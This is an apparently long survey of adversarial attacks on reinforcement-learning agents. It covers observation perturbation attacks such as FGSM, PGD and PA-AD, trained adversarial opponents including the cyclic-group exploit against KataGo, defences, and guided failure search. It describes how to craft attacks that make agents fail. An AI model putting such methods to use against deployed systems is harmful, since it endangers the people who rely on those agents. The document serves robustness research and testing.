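These theorems are about single decisions, and the experiments behind them used image classifiers. The evidence that agents have similarly flat boundaries is weaker. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) took one frame from a Pong agent and plotted the agent's action as they moved the frame in an attack direction and in a random direction perpendicular to it. The plot was a patchwork of small regions, even after they merged actions with the same effect on the paddle. Retraining on noise or on attacked frames seemed to break up the regions further. But this agent chooses its actions partly at random, and each point shows the most common of only seven choices, so some of the patchwork may come from frames where two actions were almost equally likely.

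Other evidence suggests that these vulnerabilities have a more regular structure. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) cites earlier work in which agents trained in different games were vulnerable to perturbations in similar directions, which suggests that their policies are roughly linear. The paper also computes the single direction to which an agent was most sensitive across many frames. A direction computed from one set of Freeway episodes captured 99% as much sensitivity in a second set as that set's own best direction, compared with 49% in Pong. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) found that a cost function derived from the policy was much more curved at attacked observations than at ordinary ones, so flatness near ordinary frames may not extend far.

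Agents can withstand random noise and still fail under a much smaller attack. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm to Kos and Song's agent, while an attack of 0.001 per pixel was effective. On their 42 by 42 frames, the harmless noise was about 12 times as long as the attack. Noise of up to 0.05 did severe damage, but much of that damage may have come from the average brightening of the whole frame, since their noise could only brighten pixels. At that strength, the average brightening is longer than the random part of the noise.

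The adversary's advantage grows over an episode when a failure requires wrong moves in several frames. Suppose the agent loses a round only if it makes the wrong move in four particular frames, each with r = 0.5. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes all four moves with a probability of about 7 in 10²⁷. An adversary needs a perturbation of length 0.5 in each frame, so its per-episode budget B must be √4 × 0.5 = 1. Each extra frame multiplies the expected number of random tests needed to find the failure by more than 3 million, but the budget the adversary needs grows only with the square root of the number of frames.

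Kos and Song attacked only when the agent's own estimate of its future reward was high, which was about 120 frames per episode. This was much more effective than attacking every tenth frame, which perturbed about as many frames (125). They also found that computing a perturbation once every ten frames and reusing it in between worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. Independent noise, by contrast, pushes in a different direction at every step.

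*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, for a class of decision problems, that a small change in the estimated values of actions can alter the best action only where it is narrowly better than the second best. A mistake in such a state loses little value, so there is reason to hope that most changed actions do little harm. But the distance r in pixels is roughly the gap between the two actions' scores divided by the slope, which is how steeply the network's estimates change with the input. An adversary can look for frames where both the gap and the slope are large, so that a tiny perturbation causes a harmful mistake.

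The isoperimetric inequality extends to whole episodes because it holds for regions of any shape. If we fix the random numbers that the game uses, we can treat the noise in all 100 frames of a round as one list of 705,600 numbers, and each such list leads to a win or a loss. If the agent loses 2% of these noisy rounds at σ = 0.1, then at least half of all the noisy rounds lie within 0.21 of a lost one, although the noise over a whole round has a length of about 84. An adversary would need to know both the noise and the game's future random numbers to be sure of finding the small perturbation that turns such a round into a loss. As with single images, the inequality gives no such bound for a round played without noise.

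## How much worse do agents score under attack than under random noise?

If decision boundaries are nearly flat, perturbations chosen by an attacker should do much more damage than random ones of the same size. Tests on trained agents mostly show this. In one set of results from 2022, a simulated four-legged robot kept 93% of its return when random noise disturbed its sensors, but its return fell far below zero under the strongest attack with the same limit on perturbation size. But the measured gap depends a lot on the attack, and some attacks do little more harm than noise.

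### The standard attacks

The usual attacks change only the agent's observations, within a per-step budget ε in the l-infinity norm. The earliest date from 2017, and Zhang and colleagues review them in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Huang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to agents playing Atari games. The adversary works out how the probability of the agent's preferred action a* responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that lowers this probability:

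ŝ = s − ε · sign(∇ₛ log π(a* | s))

For a linear choice between two actions, this single step is the best attack the budget allows. Real networks are nonlinear, so a common variant called projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps while staying within the budget. Both methods need the network's weights or those of a similar network, since attacks computed for one network often work on another. They also treat each frame separately, and any wrong action counts as a success. In Pong, they attack a frame where the ball is flying away just as strongly as one where it is about to reach the paddle.

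Lin and colleagues, also in 2017, let their adversary attack only some of the steps and used a generative model to plan how to lure the agent into a chosen state. Timing an attack well requires a measure of how much each decision matters. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, use the gap

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Their example of a high-scoring Pong frame shows the ball close to the agent's paddle. They designed the measure for defence, but an attacker could use it too. Good timing helps an adversary who has a per-episode budget or wants to avoid detection, but it adds no damage under a per-step budget.

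Some attacks use an estimate of Q from the agent's training. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that this estimate can be unreliable or unavailable, and proposed two attacks that don't need it. One of them, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, searches for the false observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities. It needs the network's weights but no knowledge of the game, so it may change those probabilities a lot without harming the agent's performance.

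The same paper explains why large changes matter. The value an agent loses to the best adversary is at most

α · max over s and ŝ of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. An adversary who can barely change the agent's action probabilities can therefore do only limited harm. However, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, while no attack could reduce the agent's discounted return by more than 200. The bound is informative only if TV stays below about 0.01 for every allowed perturbation.

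Zhang and colleagues' other attack, robust Sarsa (RS), trains a new estimate of Q from the fixed agent's play. The adversary then picks the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. The estimate distinguishes harmful mistakes from harmless ones, but it comes from undisturbed play, so it doesn't account for what the adversary could do on later steps.

SA-RL, the learned adversary from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, does account for them. It needs many practice episodes but not the agent's weights. However, it must learn to choose every number in the observation, which is very hard when the observation is an image.

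*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) describes an attack called PA-AD, which divides this task between two components. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, selects how to push the agent's behaviour, and an "actor" uses the network's gradients to find a perturbation that pushes it that way. In Pong, the director chooses among a few paddle movements instead of setting 7,056 pixels. In theory, PA-AD can find the best adversary, but only if the director's training succeeds and the actor finds the perturbations needed to carry out the director's choices. The attack also requires the agent's weights and many practice episodes.

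### Noise and attack with the same budget

Liang and colleagues published one of the few comparisons that include random noise. They used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make robots run or hop. Each observation is a short list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, with 11 for Hopper, 17 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and 111 for Ant.

The table shows three of their six kinds of agent. The undefended agents had ordinary training. The ATLA agents trained against a learned adversary that improved alongside them. The WocaR agents, Liang and colleagues' own, trained on an estimate of their worst-case return. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes, and the last column gives the lowest result among the MAD, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD attacks.

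| Task and budget ε | Agent | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Undefended | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| | ATLA | 6,157 | 6,164 | 2,576 |
| | WocaR | 6,032 | 5,969 | 4,269 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | Undefended | 3,167 | 2,101 | 160 |
| | ATLA | 3,291 | 3,165 | 1,232 |
| | WocaR | 3,616 | 3,633 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Undefended | 4,472 | 3,007 | 804 |
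| | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,927 | 1,224 |
| | WocaR | 4,156 | 4,244 | 2,722 |
| Ant, 0.15 | Undefended | 5,687 | 5,261 | −2,580 |
| | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,366 | 220 |
| | WocaR | 5,596 | 5,558 | 3,164 |

The undefended agents lost between 7% and 34% of their return under random noise and at least 82% under the strongest attack. Liang and colleagues tested 20 defended agents, one for each of five defences on each of the four tasks. Nineteen of these lost less than 4% of their return under noise, but all 20 lost at least 29% under the strongest attack.

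A noise test is also little help in choosing between defended agents. On Ant, the ATLA and WocaR agents score within 4% of each other under noise, but under attack the WocaR agent scores 14 times as high. On Walker2d, the ranking under noise reverses under attack. An agent trained with a defence called RADIAL scores 5,184 under noise, compared with the WocaR agent's 4,244, but under the strongest attack it scores only 1,395, about half the WocaR agent's 2,722.

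The undefended agents' scores roughly match what the geometry of single decisions predicts. The advantage of chosen perturbations over random ones is limited to about √d, which is 3.3 for Hopper, 10.5 for Ant and 84 for a single Pong frame. Noise should therefore do more harm relative to an attack when observations have fewer dimensions, and it lowered the Hopper agent's score by 34% and the Ant agent's by only 7%. Four tasks with different budgets and physics can't establish the pattern, but they suggest that noise tests could be even less informative for agents that take images as input.

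The comparison is slightly uneven because the noise column averages results from one kind of disturbance, while the attack column gives the lowest of many results. For SA-RL and PA-AD, Liang and colleagues trained 100 adversaries each and reported the worst result. Picking the lowest of 100 noisy averages makes an attack look somewhat stronger than it is, unless the tester reruns that adversary on fresh episodes. If all 100 adversaries were equally strong and returns varied by 300 points from episode to episode, the lowest average would be about 100 points too low, which is small compared with the gaps in the table.

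### Why random disturbances cancel out

The gap also appears when the adversary tampers with the agent's actions. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained six agents to drive a car around a simulated racetrack. During the tests, after every ten actions by the agent, the next action was chosen either at random or by a trained adversary. The score below counts only catastrophes, with −2.5 for each step on which the car is damaged or stuck.

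| Agent's training | No interference | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| With random actions, risk-averse | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| With an adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| With an adversary, risk-averse | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The risk-averse agents make ten estimates of each action's value and avoid actions on which the estimates disagree. A tester who used only random actions would slightly prefer the second agent to the third, although the second did twice as badly against the adversary. The fourth agent did well in every test, but Pan and colleagues tested it against only one type of trained adversary, and a stronger one might still make it crash.

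One explanation for the difference is that random pushes to a car's left and right mostly cancel out. After 100 random pushes, the typical net effect equals about ten pushes in one direction, while an adversary can use all 100 to drive the car toward a wall. The same reasoning applies to noise on observations when the agent's small mistakes add up over time. The adversary then gains both by changing each observation in a harmful direction and by keeping that direction consistent across steps.

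Agents that work in teams show a similar gap. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disturbed the observations of two members of a team playing the strategy game StarCraft. Under random noise, teams trained with a standard method called QMIX won between 90% and 94% of their games on four maps. Under Zhou and Liu's attack with the same budget, the same teams won between 0% and 29%. At each step, this attack picks the team members whose mistakes would harm the team most, then uses gradients to cause those mistakes.

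In a few cases the teams won slightly more often with noise than without it. Zhou and Liu conclude that some noise helps the agents' decisions, but they played only 32 games per setting, which is too few to show this. A rise from 97% to 100% is one extra win, and a team that wins all 32 games could still have a true failure rate of up to 9%, at 95% confidence.

### How weak attacks flatter a defence

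A suite of attacks gives only an upper bound on an agent's worst-case performance. If the attacks are weak, that bound stays close to the agent's ordinary score, and a fragile agent looks robust.

Liang and colleagues' results for the Atari game RoadRunner show how misleading testing with random noise can be. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 3/255. MinBest is the single-step attack that lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action.

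| Agent | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 45,527 | 0 | 2,985 | 203 |
| SA-DQN | 44,638 | 20,678 | 4,214 | 5,516 |
| RADIAL | 44,675 | 38,576 | 8,476 | 1,290 |
| WocaR | 44,156 | 38,720 | 10,545 | 8,239 |

Under PGD, the RADIAL agent keeps 86% of its score and does as well as the WocaR agent, but under PA-AD it keeps only 3%. A researcher could reasonably have chosen PGD, because it was the strongest of the three attacks against the undefended agents in all four games that Liang and colleagues tested. However, it was the weakest against every defended agent. An attack's success against ordinary agents is therefore a poor guide to its strength against agents trained to resist attacks.

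Giving PGD more computing power did not expose the problem either. When Liang and colleagues ran it for 50 steps instead of 10, the defended agents' scores fell no further. PGD had stopped making progress only on its own objective, which is to disturb single decisions, so this result does not show that it had found the worst case. According to Liang and colleagues, SA-DQN and RADIAL mainly smooth the network's output and do not address weaknesses that come from the game's dynamics, which PA-AD can exploit.

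A learned adversary can also fail because its training went badly. In Zhou and Liu's experiments, teams still won between 74% and 100% of their games when a learned adversary that had to choose whole observations attacked two members. On two of the four maps, it did no more damage than noise. Single-step FGSM, a much simpler attack, cut the win rate to between 6% and 42%. Zhou and Liu attribute the learned adversary's weakness to the number of joint observations, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Testing only with this adversary would have made the teams look robust.

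The problem is worse when an agent is tested with the same attack it was trained against. The ATLA agents in the MuJoCo tests were trained against SA-RL adversaries, and on Ant the ATLA agent scored 3,765 under SA-RL but 220 under PA-AD. PA-ATLA agents are trained against PA-AD instead, and on Hopper the PA-ATLA agent scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under SA-RL. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent learned to jump along on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker.

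Even a coding mistake can weaken an attack without anyone noticing. SA-PPO, another of the defences that Liang and colleagues tested, penalises the agent if a nearby observation would change its action. One version searches for the most disruptive such observation during training. The gradient is zero at the true observation, so the search adds random noise to get started. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report that the original code scaled this noise incorrectly. Early in training, when the budget is small, the search could hardly leave its starting point. Most later codebases for these defences built on that code and inherited the mistake.

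### Attackers need tuning too

A learned attacker's settings, such as its learning rate, strongly affect how much damage it does. Andam and colleagues tested whether good settings for attacking one agent also work on another. They trained agents with six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of PA-AD, each with different settings. The strongest 5% of attackers, about 22 versions, overlapped little between defences. A researcher who reuses an attack tuned on another agent may therefore conclude that the new agent is more robust, when the attack is only badly tuned for it.

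Andam and colleagues addressed this by using far more attackers. They trained RS, SA-RL and PA-AD with 776 combinations of settings and three random seeds each, which gave 2,328 attackers per agent. Earlier work typically used between 30 and 200, and they put the increase in configurations at 6 to 14 times. Evaluating six training methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task.

The ranking of attacks differed between the two sets of tests. PA-AD was the strongest attack on 21 of the 24 combinations of task and training method in Liang and colleagues' tests, but on only one of 18 in the 2026 tests, although it had the most attackers there. RS, which ignores later attacks, was the strongest on ten of the 18, and SA-RL on the other seven. The two groups used different implementations, so better tuning may not be the only reason for the change. Because the ranking isn't fixed, a tester can't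 safely use only the top attack.

The defences also looked much weaker. The WocaR results are the most striking:

| Task | Worst return, 2022 tests | Worst return, 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | −89 |
| Hopper | 2,390 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 185 |

The budgets were the same, and the WocaR agents' returns without attack either rose or fell by less than 10%. The larger set of attackers probably explains part of the drop, but how much is unclear. Andam and colleagues wrote their own version of WocaR, used a newer version of the simulator and a different type of network, and left out a smoothing penalty that earlier work had added to several methods. They also compared WocaR with a defence of their own.

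That defence, adversarial importance sampling (Advis), reuses the episodes that an agent has already played during training. For each recorded action, it approximates how likely the agent would have been to take that action under the worst perturbation at that step. It then weights the whole episode by the product

ρ = ∏ over t of π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the policy that played the episode and π_wc is the approximate worst-case policy. If an attack would halve the probability of two recorded actions and leave the others unchanged, the episode counts a quarter as much. The weighted average of the returns estimates the agent's performance under attack, and Advis trains the agent to improve it. Over long episodes these weights become unusable, since a ratio of 0.9 at each of 1,000 steps multiplies to about 10⁻⁴⁶. Advis therefore works with short stretches of play and, in some versions,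 limits the weights. The result is a useful signal for training, but it is not a certificate.

Against the full set of attackers, Advis had the best worst-case return in all three tasks. It beat the next-best method by 4,111 to 4,028 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 to 1,129 on Hopper, and 2,155 to 1,624 on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah lead is far smaller than the variation between episodes. With a different training algorithm and only RS attacks, the lead on Hopper shrank to 996 against 992. Advis also lowered returns in ordinary play, and on Hopper its return without attack was the lowest of the six methods. Andam and colleagues chose each method's final settings using the same attackers they used for the reported scores, so all of these worst-case figures may be somewhat too high.

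### Averages over attackers

A tester who uses many attackers has to decide how to summarise thousands of results, and an average can hide the worst ones. Andam and colleagues compare five agents that each faced 432 attackers. The agent with the highest mean and median has a score near zero against a few attackers, yet it ranks ahead of an agent that never fails so badly. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum together with conditional value-at-risk, which is the average score against the few percent of attackers that hurt the agent most. On Walker2d, Advis beats the SA-PPO-type defence when this average covers the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and loses to it when the average covers more. If the adversary can choose any attacker, only the minimum matters.

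The sampling theory from random tests also applies when testers sample attackers instead of perturbations. If 1% of all possible settings produce an attacker that finds an agent's weakness, a tester who draws 30 settings at random will miss all the effective ones 74% of the time, and one who draws 200 will miss them 13% of the time. In one experiment, Andam and colleagues randomly drew settings for RS attacks on PA-ATLA agents. Samples of 7 to 56 settings never produced a stronger attack than their full grid did, but the larger samples came close.

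As with perturbations, any guarantee from such a draw covers only the attack methods and ranges of settings that the tester sampled. In 2020 it would not have covered PA-AD, which didn't exist yet, and it doesn't cover opponents who act within the game.

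## What do trained opponents show about agents with excellent average play?

Many real attackers cannot tamper with an agent's inputs directly. A pedestrian can't edit the images from a self-driving car's camera, but can change what the camera records by standing somewhere unexpected. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a threat model for this situation, in which the adversary controls another player in the same environment and may take any action open to that player.

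The agent under attack, called the victim, keeps a fixed policy. This is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate an agent and then freeze it. Finding the best opponent for a fixed victim is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as is finding the best way to alter its observations, but here the adversary is rewarded for winning the game. The adversary needs to play the victim many times, but it doesn't need to see the victim's network.

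### Random and trained opponents

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to attack simulated robots from earlier research. The robots had learned by self-play, competing against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time-steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker, also trained by self-play, won 47% of its games. A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1%. The trained adversary won 86%. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

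The runner had not trained against opponents like the random and motionless blockers either, yet it beat them easily, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to make it fall.

In a further test, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78%. This showed that the adversary made the runner fall by exploiting the same information that helped the runner in ordinary games.

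The gap was smaller in other games. In a penalty shootout, random and motionless goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so random testing would have exposed a weakness. In sumo wrestling between two-legged robots, a player loses by falling, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The attack worked poorly on four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the adversary controls fewer of the victim's inputs, 15 joint positions instead of 24. Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

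Retraining the runner against a mix of the adversary and the normal blocker cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and this adversary won at least as often as the first one had. It won by tripping the runner, which suggests that the retraining had removed one weakness and left another.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar failure in robots trained alongside a simulated human who acted at random. In one typical episode, a trained adversary replaced the human and loitered near a corner. The robot stopped on its way to a box and stayed frozen for the rest of the episode.

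Testing an agent against a trained opponent works best when one player's gain is the other's loss. In cooperative tasks, an adversary can ruin the score by refusing to do its share. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that every victim scored zero in a shared coin-collecting game because the adversary collected no coins. Those scores give no information about the victims. The paper's own attacks avoided this self-sabotage and still found weaknesses in fixed policies.

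### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

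KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

The adversary started with a random network and learned only from games against frozen copies of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required querying that network but not access to its weights. It would have learned little from losing every game, so it first faced early, weaker versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more.

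The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. Repeating the training against the patched program produced a second adversary with a different strategy. It also beat the unpatched program:

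| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The result at 4,096 visits implies, with 95% confidence, that KataGo's worst-case win rate at that setting is below 4%. In Go, a low worst case is not surprising in itself, because no perturbation budget limits the adversary's moves and a perfect player could presumably beat any imperfect one. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at how much computing power the attack needed and how well the adversary played Go in general. The attack used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and the adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat.

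The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary wins by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo. The adversary first builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds. It then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

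Other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. People could adapt the strategy better. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

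### Why self-play missed the weakness

KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, mostly by playing against itself. Self-play is a much tougher test than random moves, because the opponent is strong and trying to win. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Self-play in practice has no such guarantee. It can fail when strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues found such a circle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Some researchers had expected these circles to become rare among highly skilled players.

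Tseng, McLean and colleagues suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration. If KataGo's network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the copy it plays against makes the same error and does not attack the ring. The ring then survives, so the result appears to support the wrong rating. More self-play games would add little information about rings, just as more random noise would rarely find a failure that needs an exact pattern of pixels.

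Scripted opponents did not reveal the weakness either. Wang and colleagues tried several simple fixed strategies, and none worked well against the patched KataGo.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested whether developers could make a superhuman program robust if they tried. They wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would avoid and takes substantial resources to exploit, but it did not have to be unbeatable.

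KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence, starting a small share of self-play games (initially 0.08%) from positions that occur during the cyclic attack, from December 2022. The second defence was nine rounds of training an adversary against KataGo and then retraining KataGo against that adversary. For the third, Tseng and colleagues built a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings.

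The first two defences worked well against the adversaries used in training. The table shows how the defended programs did against adversaries trained to beat them.

| Defence | New adversary's strategy | Program's visits | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
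| Cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, "atari" version | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, "atari" version | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from capturing back. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing power as training the victim.

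The "atari" adversary, named for leaving stones open to immediate capture, won only 4% of games against the nine-round defence at 4,096 visits. But the final adversary of the series won 42% even when the program searched 16 times as much. Here too, testing with a single weak attack would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

Most of the successful attacks were variants of the same idea, differing in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human, but the defended programs did not generalise from one variant to the next. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play training is a likely cause of the vulnerability and that convolutional networks are not, although they do not rule out that a deeper transformer would resist the attacks. They also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, because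 defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. The bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power over the nine rounds as retraining the victim.

Later evidence does not yet show that the problem is solved. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original cyclic adversary beat their purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24%. This is a large improvement, but they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and earlier defences also seemed to work until researchers trained new adversaries against them.

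KataGo gained a transformer network in 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but no tests against trained adversaries. Go programs still struggle with circular groups, according to Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator. No published test seems to show a top Go program withstanding an adversary newly trained to beat it.

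### Do ordinary users need to care?

KataGo remains a very strong player in normal games. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 after months of preparation, but only with a two-stone head start. Even then, he said he could not be confident of beating it consistently. By contrast, the expert who used the cyclic attack beat an earlier KataGo bot despite giving it a nine-stone head start.

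People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting either weakness. One could therefore reasonably object that these positions almost never arise in ordinary play, and that KataGo's average results are the right measure for ordinary users. This seems correct for someone reviewing their own games.

For an agent that faces opponents, the answer depends on how many of them use the attack. If that share is q, then

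overall win rate = (1 − q) · W_ordinary + q · W_attack

Suppose the agent wins 99% of ordinary games and 3% of games against opponents using the attack. Its overall win rate is still 98% if one opponent in 100 uses the attack, but 51% if half of them do.

An average-case test measures an agent's win rate when opponents use an attack as often as they did during the test. Almost no opponents used the attack on KataGo until researchers published it and people began to copy it. The agent's win rate can therefore fall without any change to the agent. Attackers can also train an adversary privately against a public program, then use its strategy on a similar closed one. A long record of good results against ordinary opponents would give no warning of this.

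## Can guided search make sampling find rare failures?

Training an opponent exposed a weakness in KataGo that years of ordinary play had not. A tester can also search for failures without an opponent, by choosing which situations to run the agent in. Such a search is useful because plain random testing needs on the order of 1/ε episodes to show that a failure rate is below ε. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that believes the harm of one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its car is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident.

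### Learning from weaker agents

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the tester chooses a starting condition x, runs the agent and records whether it fails. Chance events during the episode also affect the result, so each starting condition has its own failure probability, f*(x). In a driving task, x is 12 numbers that describe the track's shape, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In a humanoid task, x is a starting pose from a list of about 60 million. The agent must keep a simulated body standing, and it fails if the body's head drops below 0.7 metres.

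A tester who knew f* would run the agent repeatedly from the starting condition with the highest f* value until it failed. But f* is very hard to learn from the finished agent. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 random episodes and was trained on fewer than 300,000. Even testing it for as many episodes as it was trained on would give a neural network only two or three failures to learn from.

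Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures from weaker versions of the same agent. Versions from earlier in training fail more often, as do versions that add random noise to their actions to explore. The training process had already recorded these failures, so collecting them required no extra runs. The researchers trained a network to predict failure from the start x and from θ, which described how far the version's training had progressed and how much noise it used. To test the finished agent, they set θ to match it.

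A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is a product

f*(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where g measures how difficult the start is and h how failure-prone the version is. If a weak version fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, its data contain 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. The data may say little about h for the finished agent, but a search only has to rank the starts, and h is the same for all of them.

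The search draws 10,000 random starts (1,000 for driving) and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted failure probability. It repeats this with new starts until the agent fails. The table gives the median and range, across five agents, of the expected number of episodes before the first failure.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
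| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, guided search with a failure predictor cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reruns the starting conditions that led to failures during the agent's training, needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid agent.

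The starts the search found were more dangerous when it had more candidates to choose from. When it picked the best of 1,000 candidates, the median humanoid agent took 173 episodes to fail. The median fell to 33 episodes with 10,000 candidates and 11 with 100,000. With 100,000 candidates, the agent failed from about 9% of the chosen starts, so at least one start must have a failure probability at least that high, which is 10,000 times the average. The median was still falling at 100,000 candidates, so there is no sign that the search had reached the worst start.

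### How weighting corrects the failure rate

A guided search greatly exaggerates how often the agent fails in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this. If a start has probability p(x) under the test distribution and q(x) under the guided search, each failure from it counts as p(x)/q(x) failures:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. On average, the start x contributes q(x) · f*(x) · p(x)/q(x) to each run. The q(x) cancels, leaving p(x) · f*(x), which is what x contributes to the true failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated tests. This holds for any q that gives some probability to every possible start from which the agent can fail.

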